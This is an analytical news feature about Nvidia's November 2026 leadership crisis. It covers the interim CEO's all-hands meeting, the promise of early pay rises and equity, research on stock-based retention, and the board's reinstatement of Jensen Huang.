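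| Ian Buck | Head of the data centre business | Future AI chips |
| Dwight Diercks | Senior vice-president, software engineering | Open AI models and the Hugging Face purchase |
| Andrew Bell | Senior vice-president, engineering | Server racks and whole data centres |
| Debora Shoquist | Executive vice-president, operations | Suppliers |
| Nick Parker | Executive vice-president, worldwide business operations | Customers and partners |
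| Jeff Fisher | Senior vice-president, GeForce | Graphics cards for games |

Jonah Alben, who leads GPU engineering, also took part, but 曾 attributes no particular remark to him.

Kress hosted the meeting and closed it. The order of the other speakers is uncertain. 凤凰网 describes Jones first, then Malachowsky, Buck and Diercks, while The Korea Daily puts Buck before Malachowsky and Jones near the end. Both retell the same New York Times report, so at least one of them rearranged the speakers, as news articles often do to put the most important remarks first.

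It is also doubtful that staff got to ask questions. Huang usually ran these meetings himself, and employees could question him directly, according to DIGITIMES. None of the accounts based on the recording or the video describes an employee asking a question on 18 November, or an executive answering one. The meeting had nine speakers and lasted less than an hour, so even without questions each had only about six minutes. A brief exchange could have gone unreported, but a long one would probably have been reported, given how much staff wanted to know. 曾 attributes the published count of questions sent in before the meeting, and the ranking of their subjects, to Wired.

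### Kress on continuity

Kress thanked employees and told them that Nvidia's ambitions, its passion for innovation, and its commitment to customers, partners and shareholders would not change. In 凤凰网's rendering, she asked them to remember that they could handle all of this.

That last remark may be a translation of "We've got this", which Kress had told investors on the earnings call the day before. Hinchliffe (2026) put the phrase in the headline of *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*. If so, employees heard much the same message on Wednesday as financial analysts had on the call.

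*Nvidia promises employee pay raises, equity before December to quell unrest* (Freedman, 2026) reported another reassurance from the meeting, "we're going to be fine".

Kress's promise of continuity was easy to believe in the short term. She had been Huang's finance chief for 13 years, and the people around her on stage already ran the parts of the business they described. The promise was harder to assess over a longer period, because Kress could speak for the company only until the board chose a permanent chief executive, who might want to change the strategy.

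### Jones on Huang and the search

Jones gave staff the same answer about Huang that he had given investors the previous afternoon. According to 凤凰网, he acknowledged Huang's enormous contribution and said their long friendship had made the board's recent decisions especially hard.

According to 凤凰网, Jones said clearly at the all-hands meeting that Huang would not return to the post. On the earnings call, he had said that the board "does not intend" to reinstate Huang, which left some room for a change of mind. He may have hardened his position overnight, or the difference may have come from translation. Either way, staff had little reason to expect the reversal five days later.

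The board had hired an outside recruitment firm to look for a successor. Jones called Huang one of a kind and told staff it was unrealistic to look for another like him. But he said there were good candidates with engineering experience, strategic judgement, leadership ability and a good fit with the company's culture. The Korea Daily also lists exceptional intelligence and a strong record of business results.

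Almost any serious candidate to run a large chip company would meet those criteria. They don't show whether the directors preferred an insider, who would know the products and probably keep the strategy, or an outsider, who would be further from the scandal. The accounts include no decision date or shortlist, and Jones may not have had either, since the search was less than a week old.

Buck, whom The Korea Daily describes as a frequently mentioned candidate for chief executive, spoke to the whole company at the meeting where the chair described the search. He runs by far the largest division, so he would have belonged on the programme anyway, and there is no sign that the board meant his speech as an audition.

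### Malachowsky on the founding values

Malachowsky founded Nvidia in 1993 with Huang and Curtis Priem. His speech seems to have been the most personal of the meeting, and at one point he choked up, according to 凤凰网. He recalled that the three founders had agreed at the start to hold to the highest standards, be honest, keep innovating, and speak candidly with one another. He said these core values had brought the company to where it was, and he urged staff to keep to them.

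He then turned to the scandal. The Korea Daily reports that he said Huang had violated the first of the values. According to 凤凰网, he said the breach of core standards in recent events disturbed him deeply. The second version names no one, although everyone in the audience must have known whom he meant. Without his exact words, it is unclear how openly he accused his co-founder.

Until then, the case against Huang had come from the board, and many employees who wanted him back distrusted its reasons. Jones had given investors a legalistic explanation, that Huang had breached the code of conduct. Even the milder version mattered because it came from Malachowsky, who had worked with Huang for 33 years and had helped write the standards in question. Staff could not easily dismiss him as a director who didn't understand what Huang meant to Nvidia.

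Malachowsky's speech also supported the board's account of the problem. Like Jones, he spoke of standards of conduct, and he is not reported to have mentioned spying or national security. His objection would therefore stand even if the investigators found no link to foreign intelligence, so the petition's complaint about unproven suspicions of spying doesn't apply to it. Huang had conceded part of Malachowsky's objection in his public letter the day before.

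But Malachowsky's appeal to candour was hard to reconcile with the rest of the meeting. An employee who took it seriously could reasonably ask what exactly Huang had done and why the board had lost confidence in him within three days. The accounts of the meeting contain no answer to either question.

### Products and acquisitions

Buck told staff not to worry about the design and manufacture of the next generations of AI chips, because the existing team knew how to carry out the plans. He was well placed to give this reassurance, but it covered only the plans Nvidia already had. Huang's supporters were more worried about who would choose the products after those, and Buck is not reported to have addressed that.

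Bell described how Nvidia had moved from designing chips to building server systems and then whole racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers in a data centre. In 2027, it plans to offer modular equipment that lets a customer install eight racks at a time, according to 曾. Nvidia eventually wants to sell customers entire AI data centres. Employees could check the 2027 plan within about a year, but they could not check most of the morning's other statements that soon.

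Diercks said Nvidia would keep supporting both open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and closed ones, which their developers keep to themselves. He also said the company would go ahead with its purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and the data for training them. Nvidia had announced the purchase, for about $12.9 billion, in September 2026 and expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

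Staff had some reason to wonder about that deal, because a new chief executive might not want a large acquisition that Huang had begun, and regulators still had to approve it. Diercks could address the first concern, at least while the interim leadership lasted, but not the second. Nvidia had also promised to keep Hugging Face open to developers who use other companies' chips, and 曾 mentions no change to that commitment.

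Fisher spoke about graphics cards, the product on which Nvidia built its business. He said the company still ships tens of millions of graphics products a year and serves about 250 million gamers, creators and developers. He also assured staff that games still had a future at Nvidia. Gaming staff had worried about this since long before the scandal, because data centres had already come to provide almost all of the company's revenue.

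Executives also confirmed that GTC DC, Nvidia's developer conference in Washington, would go ahead on 1 December. 凤凰网 reported that several of them would share the keynote. Although he had resigned, Huang was due to attend a closed-door briefing in Congress at around the same time with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.

### Suppliers and customers

Shoquist addressed the fear that Nvidia's supply chain depended on Huang's friendships. She said supplier relationships did not rest on him alone, because the companies had long worked together on product development, production capacity and commercial agreements. Executives also said Nvidia would keep working closely with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

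This contradicted Musk's claim about handshake deals. Shoquist runs operations and knows the contracts far better than Musk does, but she had an obvious reason to calm people. The long-term supply agreements that Kress had described to analysts are better evidence for her side, because a written agreement doesn't depend on who is chief executive, though it may not cover everything. When a supplier has too little capacity for all its customers, it has some choice about whom to help first, and a personal relationship could count for a lot.

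Parker told staff that customers and partners had got in touch to express support since Huang left, and that more of Nvidia's senior executives would now share the work of managing those relationships. The expressions of support are weak evidence, since a customer waiting for scarce chips has good reason to be polite. The plan to share the work is more informative, because it amounts to an admission that Huang had done much of it himself and that no single person would replace him.

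### The closing song

Kress ended with a story about watching a University of Florida football game, where tens of thousands of fans sang together. She used it to urge employees to stay united and told them they could get through the difficulties together. The audience applauded, and the sound system played Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down".

Petty grew up in Gainesville, where the university is, and crowds at its home games sing the song in his memory. The song therefore fit the story, and Kress probably chose it for its association with a crowd acting as one. Some listeners could also have heard it as a comment on the board's refusal to take Huang back, though that interpretation soon became outdated.

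### Which worries the executives answered

Employees got their most definite answer on pay, learning that rises and additional grants would come several months before the annual pay review. Reports of the meeting do not give the amounts. Employees also got a definite answer about Huang's future, which turned out to be wrong.

Staff heard about the process for choosing a permanent chief executive and the qualities sought, but not when one would be appointed. Anyone who wanted to judge the new chief executive before deciding whether to stay did not know whether to wait two months or a year.

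Khalil warned that employees would leave, but got only an indirect reply. Jones ruled out Huang's return, the one remedy Khalil had asked for. Extra shares and confident speeches about products may persuade some people to stay, but Huang's admirers, who joined to work for him, still won't have him as their leader.

Staff who wanted openness from the board got the least from the meeting. Malachowsky told them in general terms what had gone wrong, and Jones, who had emailed them on 12 November, appeared in person. But neither is reported to have described the conduct in question, explained what changed the directors' minds between 8 and 11 November, or given a timetable for Kim's investigation. The petition had asked for most of this.

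Neither Business Insider, which had a recording of the meeting, nor The New York Times, which had the video, reported a new explanation of Huang's exit. This is fairly good evidence that the executives didn't give one, though not proof, since news accounts leave things out. A new explanation would have been the most newsworthy part of the meeting, and both outlets would almost certainly have led with it.

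The executives had reasons to withhold details. The investigation was still open, and detailed remarks from the chair could have prejudiced it or given Huang grounds for a legal complaint. The executives must also have assumed that anything they said on a company-wide stream would become public, as it did within a day. These reasons apply less to the investigation's timetable and scope, which a board can often describe without discussing the evidence.

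Employees heard at the meeting that Huang was not coming back, which presumably pleased some of those he had alienated through his closeness to Trump and his position on AI safety evaluations. None of the reported speeches addressed whether Nvidia would change its approach to either subject without him, and Kress's assurance that the company's direction would stay the same gave those employees little reason to expect a change.

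## The promise of early pay rises and equity

Kress promised employees that they would receive higher salaries and more equity in December, several months before the annual pay review. The reports don't give the amounts, and it is unclear whether the rises would replace those due at the next review or add to them. Research on share-based pay suggests that an offer like this can delay departures, especially among people whose shares have lost value. The offer gave employees much less reason to stay if their complaint was with the board.

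### December or before December

凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kress told staff the company's greatest wish was to look after every one of them, and that she wanted them to feel good about Nvidia and not worry about their pay. The rises and the equity would both take effect in December, it said, and management intended them to help retain staff during the change of leadership.

Freedman instead wrote in the headline that staff would get the money and shares "before December", which is almost certainly a slip. 曾, whose article relays Business Insider's account of the recording, also put the rises in December, so two newsrooms with separate access to the meeting reported the same month. Freedman's article appeared at 10:40 am California time, less than an hour after the meeting ended, and its standfirst mentions only "an advanced schedule". The headline writer probably merged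 two facts, that the rises would come in December and that this was before the usual review.

The earlier date would also have been hard to meet. Nvidia would have had seven working days at most, with Thanksgiving in the middle, to set new pay for its whole workforce.

Even "in December" is ambiguous. A company can tell people their new salary in December and start paying it in January, or grant shares in December and start the vesting period later.

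### What Nvidia did not disclose

Two days after the meeting, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Moves Pay Reviews to December After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not disclosed the value or vesting terms of the new equity. The reports also don't include the size of the salary rises, who would qualify, or the type of equity. Restricted stock units are by far the most likely type, since Nvidia pays most of its share-based compensation that way.

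Kress's remark about looking after every employee suggests a broad offer, but it was not a promise that everyone would get both a rise and a grant. Nvidia normally varies rises from person to person and could have done the same in December, giving large grants to the chip designers rivals most wanted and very little to everyone else.

How well the equity retained employees would depend largely on its vesting terms. If a $40,000 grant vested in full after a year, an employee would lose all of it by leaving before December 2027, but would have no more of it to wait for after that. If it vested in four equal yearly parts, the employee would receive $10,000 a year at a steady share price and still have $10,000 to lose in the fourth year. If it vested immediately, it would be a bonus that the employee could collect before resigning.

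### An early rise or an extra one

The press reports leave it unclear whether the December rises would replace those due at the next annual review, which is the most important gap. EconoTimes wrote that Nvidia was "moving" its pay reviews to December, which sounds like the same review on an earlier date, but 凤凰网 described the equity as extra, which sounds like an addition. Neither outlet quotes Kress on the point, and staff may have left the meeting with different ideas of what she had offered.

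The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Nvidia. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 and would normally get a 5% rise in March. Under Kress's promise, the engineer gets that rise in December, three months early. The table compares the engineer's pay with and without the promise. For simplicity, it calculates both rises on the original salary and ignores later ones.

| What happens | Salary from December | Salary from March | Gain over one year | Gain over four years |
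|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early rise | $200,000 | $210,000 | None | None |
| The December rise replaces the March rise | $210,000 | $210,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| The December rise comes on top of the March rise | $210,000 | $220,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If the December rise only replaces the March one, the engineer gains a one-time $2,500 before tax. Few people would turn down a job elsewhere for that. An extra 5% on top of the March rise is worth $10,000 a year, or $40,000 over four years, which is 16 times as much. It also raises the base for later percentage rises.

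The gain from an early rise grows with the number of months it is brought forward, so if the normal rise came in June, the engineer would gain $5,000. If Nvidia moved its reviews to December permanently, each later rise would also arrive early, and the engineer would gain a few thousand dollars every year. But if Nvidia gave a rise in December and then returned to the old calendar in spring 2028, staff would wait more than a year for the next one.

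Timing affects equity differently from pay rises, because the share price moves. If Nvidia fixed the new grants in dollars, a $60,000 grant converted at $150, roughly the share price that week, would be 400 shares. If Nvidia had waited until spring and the price had recovered to $200, the same grant would have been only 300 shares. An employee could therefore gain a lot from an early grant even if it replaced the spring one. But if the price had fallen to $120, waiting would have brought 500 shares. The reports don't establish whether Nvidia meant to fix these grants in dollars.

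Outsiders cannot estimate the total cost without knowing the amounts and how many people are eligible, but Nvidia could clearly afford a generous offer. Its share-based pay for all of fiscal 2026 cost about a tenth of the profit it had just reported for a single quarter.

### How salary and shares keep people

A salary rise works by narrowing the gap between an employee's pay and an outside offer. If a rival offers the engineer earning $200,000 a salary of $230,000, a 5% rise cuts the difference from $30,000 to $20,000. Some people will move for $30,000 but not for $20,000, since changing jobs is disruptive. But the rise doesn't penalise leaving, because the engineer keeps the money already paid. The rival can also restore the gap by offering $10,000 more.

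New RSUs make leaving more expensive. They could also replace some of what staff had lost since the autumn, especially for those who had joined in 2026. A dollar-based grant buys more shares when the price is low, so employees who expected a recovery had good reason to want a grant in November.

The promise could have helped Nvidia keep staff before it paid them anything more. An employee thinking of resigning in late November now had a reason to wait a few weeks and find out what the offer was worth, which would have got Kress through the most turbulent period. But because she gave no figures, employees were free to imagine generous ones, and a small rise in December might have disappointed them more than no promise at all.

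### Pay that follows outside offers

Economists have long puzzled over why large companies give shares or options to ordinary employees, who can hardly affect the share price. Chang (2001), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a new manager at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders. The manager's own options might gain less than a dollar, which is too little to motivate harder work.

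In *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2002), the Stanford economist Paul Oyer proposed that companies use such pay mainly to keep people. His theoretical model assumes that changing pay is costly and that employees get better outside offers when their own company is doing well. In a boom, rivals bid more for engineers, but the engineers' unvested equity has also gained value, so the employer needn't negotiate a rise with each of them. In a slump, their equity loses value, but they stay because rivals are offering less too.

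According to Chang, an employer in the model can handle changes in market pay by renegotiating each time, tying part of pay to its own performance, or paying more than the market rate throughout. Nvidia had relied heavily on shares, and their rising price had given staff large increases without a manager's approval. With the December offer, Kress was renegotiating. In Oyer's terms, that makes sense if Nvidia's shares had fallen and outside offers had not.

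Oyer describes this danger in *The "Dos" and "Don'ts" of Options Grants*, a strategy+business article for managers. It compares accountants at two software companies, one in Palo Alto and one in Chicago. When the technology industry slumps, the Palo Alto accountants lose money on their options but have few other places to go, because most local employers are in the same trouble. Chicago has plenty of employers outside technology that are still hiring, so the accountants there find their cash pay too low and many leave.

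The part of the fall in Nvidia's share price that came from the sell-off in AI shares put its engineers in Palo Alto's position, because the sell-off had hurt Nvidia's rivals too. The rest put them in Chicago's position, because Huang's resignation hurt only Nvidia and gave competitors no reason to offer chip designers less. Under the model, Nvidia therefore has a stronger reason to make up the loss since the resignation than the whole loss since the peak. In the earlier worked example, making up the loss since the resignation took about 45 more units, compared with 176 for the whole loss.

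The division is imprecise because the scandal may have contributed to the earlier losses. The model is also limited to pay. People in it compare what they earn with what they could earn elsewhere, regardless of who runs the company.

### What happened to turnover at other companies

Much of the evidence on equity and quitting concerns stock options, which respond differently from RSUs to changes in the share price. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants one option and one RSU when its shares are at $150. If the price rises to $180, the option is worth $30 to someone who uses it and the RSU is worth $180. If the price falls to $120, using the option would mean paying $150 for a share that sells for $120, but the RSU is still worth $120.

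An option is "underwater" when the share price is below its fixed price. Boudreau and co-authors studied top US executives between 1996 and 2006 and found that underwater options were associated with more voluntary departures, even after allowing for the options' estimated value. According to the consultancy Aon, most technology companies had moved their non-executive staff to RSUs by 2014, partly because options were so volatile. Nvidia's staff benefited from that change in November 2026, when RSUs granted near the peak had lost more than a third of their value but options granted at the same time would have been far underwater.

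*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) provides the most relevant test of what a large grant to ordinary employees does. It tracks turnover at many companies' individual workplaces after a company made a large, broad grant of options. Turnover fell in the year of the grant and the two years after it, by about 2% of the workforce a year. At a company that normally loses 20% of its people annually and gives options to half of them, that would mean about a fifth fewer departures among the recipients.

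A company that makes a large option grant may also be improving in other ways that persuade people to stay. To account for this, Aldatmaz and colleagues looked at how the stock market performed after each grant. Unvested options are worth little after the market does poorly, so they should then give few people a reason to stay. Turnover fell only when the market had done well, which is good evidence that the options caused the fall.

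But most of the effect was temporary. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose above its usual level and reversed 87% of the earlier reduction on average. In the abstract of the published paper, Aldatmaz and colleagues describe the later increase as equal to the earlier fall. Many people who stayed for their options had evidently only delayed leaving.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found the same pattern in the records of individual employees. Vesting dates in their data were close to random, so they could compare resignations just after a vesting date with the number otherwise expected. The rate of quitting among option holders rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. The options had delayed departures by three to five months. Only voluntary departures showed the effect, as one would expect if people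 were timing their exits to collect their shares.

These results are hard to convert into a forecast for Nvidia. Its turnover was 3.7%, so there were few departures to prevent in an ordinary year, and cutting them by a fifth would only lower turnover to about 3%. Many more employees could have been at risk of leaving after Huang's resignation, but nobody had measured how many. Nvidia's staff also already held a lot of unvested stock, and another grant presumably does less to retain an employee than a first one. RSUs should be more dependable than options in a falling market, since they keep most of their value.

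The research does support a modest version of Kress's plan. Aldatmaz and colleagues point out that even a temporary reduction in turnover can be worthwhile when a company particularly needs to keep its people and expects many to leave. Nvidia fit that description well in November. It expected to have a new chief executive in the following months, and it most needed experienced engineers to stay until then.

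### Money and the dispute over leadership

The best argument for the offer is that staff had asked about pay. It was the most common subject among the questions they submitted before the meeting, ahead of demands for more openness from the board, according to 凤凰网. Kress, the interim chief executive, could also do something about pay. She couldn't give employees the leader they wanted, because the directors would decide who ran Nvidia and their chair had already ruled out Huang, but she could at least stop them losing money as well.

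The shares had fallen further since Huang's resignation, so his departure could also make employees worry about money. Even someone who is unhappy about the board's decision may well stay for an additional grant if their outside offer is only slightly better.

Still, the number of questions on a subject doesn't show how strongly people felt about it. Employees often ask about pay at company meetings, particularly after the share price falls. Thousands may have wanted to know about their next rise without any thought of leaving, while a smaller group, which matters more for retention, was ready to quit over Huang's resignation.

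More money did little to address that group's complaints. Dai was leaving because nobody would explain Huang's exit, and a larger grant wouldn't provide an explanation. Khalil had told the directors that Nvidia needed Huang's relationships and judgement, which a pay rise can't supply. One employee saw the extra compensation as a short-term incentive and doubted it would secure lasting loyalty, according to a Business Insider report that EconoTimes cited via the Indian newspaper Mint. That is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the research on what happens after vesting.

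Some of the people Nvidia most wanted to keep hardly needed the money. Fortune (2024) relayed an account of a mid-level employee who bought shares through the company's purchase plan for 18 years and reportedly retired with $62 million worth. Few employees can have done so well, but a senior engineer with a tenth of that could afford to ignore a 5% rise.

Equity has another weakness in a leadership dispute, because employees value it according to how well they expect the company to do. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) used survey data on middle managers' pay to test several explanations for broad option plans. They rejected the idea that companies use options to make people work harder, and found the data more consistent with companies using them to keep staff and attract people who are optimistic about the company. They calculated that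 a somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise about 25% a year would prefer the usual mix of salary and options to a cash package that cost the employer the same.

An engineer who thought Nvidia would decline without Huang would value a grant of its shares at less than the market price, and might prefer a rival's shares or cash. Kress's equity was therefore most attractive to employees who already trusted the new leadership, and least attractive to those who agreed with Khalil. The salary rise didn't have this problem, but it gave employees nothing to forfeit if they left.

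Most of the money in a broad offer would also have gone to people who would have stayed anyway. Retention grants for a few hundred engineers would have cost less, but managers would have had to guess who was likely to leave, and colleagues left out might have resented it. Staff had publicly opposed the board over the previous week, so Kress had good reason to avoid a new grievance.

On balance, the offer was a sensible way to gain time, provided the rises were extra and the shares took at least a year to vest. It was worth much less if Nvidia was only bringing forward what staff would have received in the spring. The board also needed to use the time to find a chief executive the engineers wanted to work for. Otherwise, many of Huang's admirers could have collected their new shares and left.

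## How staff received the meeting, and what Huang's return changed

Most of what outsiders know about staff reactions to the meeting comes from two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. One, who attended, said the general mood was that people wanted Huang back. The other said employees welcomed the executives' remarks and the leadership team's openness. Five days later the board brought Huang back, so keeping the pay promise fell to a leadership that had changed again.

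### Two accounts of the mood

Both accounts appear in Sing Tao Daily's Chinese-language article *英偉達開全員大會 承諾加薪穩軍心* (2026). The Korean site Newsway, relaying CNBC in *엔비디아 '보상 앞당기기' 꺼냈지만* (2026), also described a divided mood, with some employees still publicly calling for Huang.

The two accounts could both be right. An engineer might badly want Huang back and still appreciate hearing from nine executives in person after a week in which the new leadership had communicated mostly by email. But the accounts come from only two people, and the workforce numbers about 42,000. The attendee could judge the mood in the Santa Clara room but not among employees watching on Microsoft Teams. Sing Tao Daily describes the other person only as someone familiar with the matter, so that person might have been close to the executives. The praise for the executives' openness is a little surprising, because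 they explained little about Huang's exit.

The applause at the end is also weak evidence of what staff thought of the board, since people usually clap after a rousing speech like Kress's.

Huang's supporters had an obvious reason to complain, because Jones had ruled out a return while Kim was still investigating. The board could answer that the breach of the code of conduct didn't depend on Kim's findings, but Jones gave staff too little detail to judge whether the breach was serious enough to end Huang's career at Nvidia.

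No survey of Nvidia's staff seems to have appeared after the meeting. The published accounts of the mood are based on very few people, even counting the three current and former employees who had told The New York Times about colleagues' unease with Huang.

### Pressure on the board after the meeting

The campaign for Huang kept growing after Kress's meeting. On 20 November, a Hindustan Times headline put the number of "employees" seeking his return at 10,000 (*Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return*, 2026). The figure probably comes from the Stand with Jensen website, which had counted about 7,500 self-described employees on 15 November.

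If all 10,000 signers worked at Nvidia, they made up about 24% of the workforce, compared with 18% five days earlier. The newspaper sensibly put "employees" in quotation marks, since nobody had verified the signers. The increase is also weak evidence of the meeting's effect. Some people may have signed because Jones had refused to take Huang back, but others may just have heard about the petition later.

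If any of Huang's direct reports pressed the directors after Khalil's letter, they seem to have done so in private. The loudest public support for Huang came from outside the company. Paul Graham, founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote on Friday 20 November that everyone in tech except the directors thought the directors had made a huge mistake (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

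Investors were putting much more measurable pressure on the board. Sing Tao Daily reported that several Wall Street firms, including Bernstein and Evercore, had downgraded Nvidia's shares despite its strong results. The share price fell steeply in the two trading days after the meeting.

The size of that fall can be calculated from later prices. The shares jumped 31% on Monday 23 November, then fell 5.86% on Tuesday to close at $155.38, according to Dina (2026), in *‘I made some terrible mistakes’*. That implies a close of about $165 on Monday and $126 on Friday 20 November, so the $145.98 that InTickers printed on a page dated the 20th was probably an earlier price.

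The table applies these prices to an employee with 1,000 unvested RSUs. All the prices except the last are estimates.

| Moment | Share price | Value of 1,000 unvested RSUs |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the news of the resignation | $174 | $174,000 |
| Around the meeting of 18 November | $151 | $151,000 |
| Close on 20 November | $126 | $126,000 |
| Close on 23 November, after the reinstatement | $165 | $165,000 |
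| Close on 24 November | $155.38 | $155,380 |

This employee lost about $23,000 on paper between the resignation and the meeting, and another $25,000 over the next two days. Kress had promised extra equity before the worst of the fall in the share price, so a grant that looked generous on the Wednesday could have looked inadequate by the Friday.

With 24.1 billion shares, a drop in the share price from $174 to $126 cuts Nvidia's value by almost $1.2 trillion. *젠슨 황, 전사회의 개최* (2026), an article in the Korean outlet inews24 that draws on the Financial Times, similarly puts the loss during Huang's 11-day absence at more than $1 trillion.

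### The board's reversal

On Sunday 22 November, President Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, which he said would be best for the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia announced the next morning that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Huang immediately became president, chief executive and a director again.

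Nvidia's announcement gave two main reasons for the board's decision to reinstate Huang. After discussions and meetings with him, the board was satisfied about his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". It was also confident, based on input from "senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. Jones added that the reinstatement was in the best interests of "stockholders, employees, partners and customers".

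The first reason addresses the board's doubts about Huang's candour, which were one of the concerns behind the resignation. The announcement doesn't describe what he told the directors to change their minds. The second reason addresses a concern about national security, which Jones had not cited to justify the resignation.

Neither reason changes the fact that Huang broke the code. He admitted it again the day after his return, so the directors must have decided either that they could accept the breach or that keeping him out had become too harmful.

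The investigation was still open too. The board said the committee's work would "proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate. Nvidia was looking for its first chief compliance officer, who would report to a committee of the board. Nolan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

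The board rejected Huang on 18 November and took him back on 23 November, both times without the investigators' findings. His supporters could object to the first decision on those grounds and his critics to the second, and Nolan reported that some critics did. The board could have invited Huang back later if the investigators had cleared him, but now that he is running the company again, the directors may have to remove him a second time if the investigators find something serious.

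### What changed the directors' minds

The board's statement is direct evidence that the US government played a part, but it is much less clear whether officials only answered a question about security or also pressed for a particular decision.

Trump claimed to have "convinced" the board, and TechSpot relayed a report that he had phoned into a board meeting to urge directors to reinstate Huang. According to Dina, Huang told staff on 24 November that it was "completely untrue" that Trump had pressured the board. He said the directors had gathered facts, evaluated the whole situation and received assurances from the administration.

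Both men had reasons to describe events as they did. Trump benefits from appearing to have rescued an important company, and Huang needs employees to believe that he owes his job to the board. Huang was not a director while the board was deciding, so he may know parts of its discussions only secondhand. If the report of the call is correct, the president probably applied some pressure, though the directors might have made the same decision without it.

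The evidence that investors influenced the board's reversal is circumstantial but strong. The board refused Huang on 17 and 18 November, the shares lost about a sixth of their value by the 20th, and the board reversed itself on the 23rd. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune that the directors "had no choice". Directors of a listed company would struggle to ignore a $1 trillion loss, particularly when many shareholders blamed their decision for it.

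The 31% jump suggests that investors valued Huang's return highly, though part of it may instead have reflected the government's assurance. Investors learned the same morning that the president supported Huang and that officials saw no security risk, which made harsh treatment of Nvidia in Washington less likely.

Staff pressure is the hardest of these influences to assess. Jones named employees among those who would benefit from the decision, and Huang thanked them for their "extraordinary support". But companies routinely mention employees in such statements, and the announcement doesn't refer to the petition, Khalil's letter or any risk of departures.

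The timing suggests that staff pressure was not enough by itself. When the directors refused Huang on 17 November, they already had Khalil's letter, and the petition had about 7,500 signatures from self-described employees. The fall in the share price or the president's intervention seems more likely to have changed their minds than another 2,500 unverified signatures.

Staff could still have had an indirect effect. The fear of losing engineers gave investors a reason to sell, and the directors may have expected a new chief executive to inherit a workforce that had openly asked for someone else. Reinstating Huang would also have been harder if thousands of employees had been campaigning against him. Most likely, investors and the government prompted the reversal and support among staff made it easier, but this is an inference, since no director has publicly explained how they weighed the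 three influences.

### Huang's welcome at headquarters

Huang spoke to employees in the lobby of the Santa Clara headquarters on the Monday. He said he was "terribly sorry" for what he had put them through, and an employee walked across the room and hugged him while others cheered, according to Stevenson's *Woman hugs Jensen Huang in emotional return to Nvidia* (2026). He promised to be "a better CEO the second time around". Staff also chanted his name, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Nvidia staff chant, holler and hug at Huang's triumphant return* (2026).

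The videos are good evidence that many employees were delighted, but not of what the whole workforce thought, because people who dreaded Huang's return were unlikely to go down to the lobby to watch it. Some employees reportedly called his return "the worst outcome", a phrase Freedman (2026) put in the headline of *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ*.

Those employees may have had new reasons for their view. Nolan wrote that reports of a belligerent management style and romantic relationships inside the company emerged while technology founders were rallying behind Huang. Any employee who had complained about either was now working for him again.

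### The all-hands meeting of 24 November

Huang held his own all-hands meeting the next day. It lasted about an hour, and he took no questions, according to Dina. The journalist Marisa Kabas listened to the audio and published his remarks as *TRANSCRIPT* (Kabas, 2026), so the record of his wording is more reliable than anything available from Kress's meeting.

Someone in the audience shouted "I love you!" as Huang began. He called it the hardest company meeting he had ever done, and said the only harder meeting had been with his wife. He then asked for applause for Kress, who he said had done "an incredible job under extraordinary circumstances", and then for the executive team.

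His apology was more specific than the email of 8 November. He again admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and then separated that from his offence against the company: "Where I crossed the line is I violated our company's code of conduct." He said he and Malachowsky had probably written the code together, and that the violation was why he had submitted his resignation. He would have asked the same of any employee, he told them.

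The week before, many staff had wanted an explanation for his departure, and now they had one from the person best placed to give it. It is still incomplete, because a breach of the code doesn't by itself explain why the directors lost confidence in him within three days.

Huang also tried to explain why he had returned if resigning had been the right thing to do. He said the company always considers the facts and circumstances of a violation, for him as for everyone else. According to TechSpot, he told staff that "it won't be tolerated" did not mean Nvidia would immediately dismiss anyone who broke the code.

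This is a sensible general policy, since codes of conduct cover both trivial and serious breaches. But an ordinary employee who had resigned over a violation would not have had a president and a group of famous founders arguing for a second chance, or a $1 trillion fall in market value as a reason to grant one. Employees won't be able to judge how evenly Nvidia applies the principle until it handles a violation by someone less valuable to the company.

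Huang promised some checks on his own behaviour. Human resources would send the board feedback about him every month, and he planned monthly feedback sessions with employees, Dina reported, citing The New York Times and The Information. He also said colleagues at every level would assess him in a 360-degree review. He admitted that when he goes too far with people, "it belittles them, it disempowers them", and said he was spending 90 minutes a day in therapy. The monthly reports are potentially the strongest of these measures because the board can dismiss him, provided that employees trust human resources enough to be frank.

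Huang offered less to employees who disliked his closeness to Trump. He said he would advise the president on policy and do the same for a future president.

### Huang on succession

The board had been looking for a permanent chief executive when Kress met staff, and Huang's return ended the immediate need for one. He told employees that Nvidia did not need a conventional succession plan because it already had many capable leaders running different parts of the business, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Tuesday Jensen Huang Said Nvidia Doesn't Need a Succession Plan* (2026). According to inews24, he argued that grooming one of his direct reports as heir would create an unnecessary hierarchy, and that the board should choose a successor based on what Nvidia needs when he leaves.

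"All day long, this company can run autonomously, and you saw it," Huang said, according to TechSpot. Nvidia did keep operating without him, but 11 days is a very short test, and everything the company sold in that time came from decisions made while he was in charge.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for bringing him back. Khalil and many other supporters had told the board that nobody could replace Huang. If they were right, Nvidia badly needs a plan for losing him. The directors had less reason to reverse their decision if the company runs well without him.

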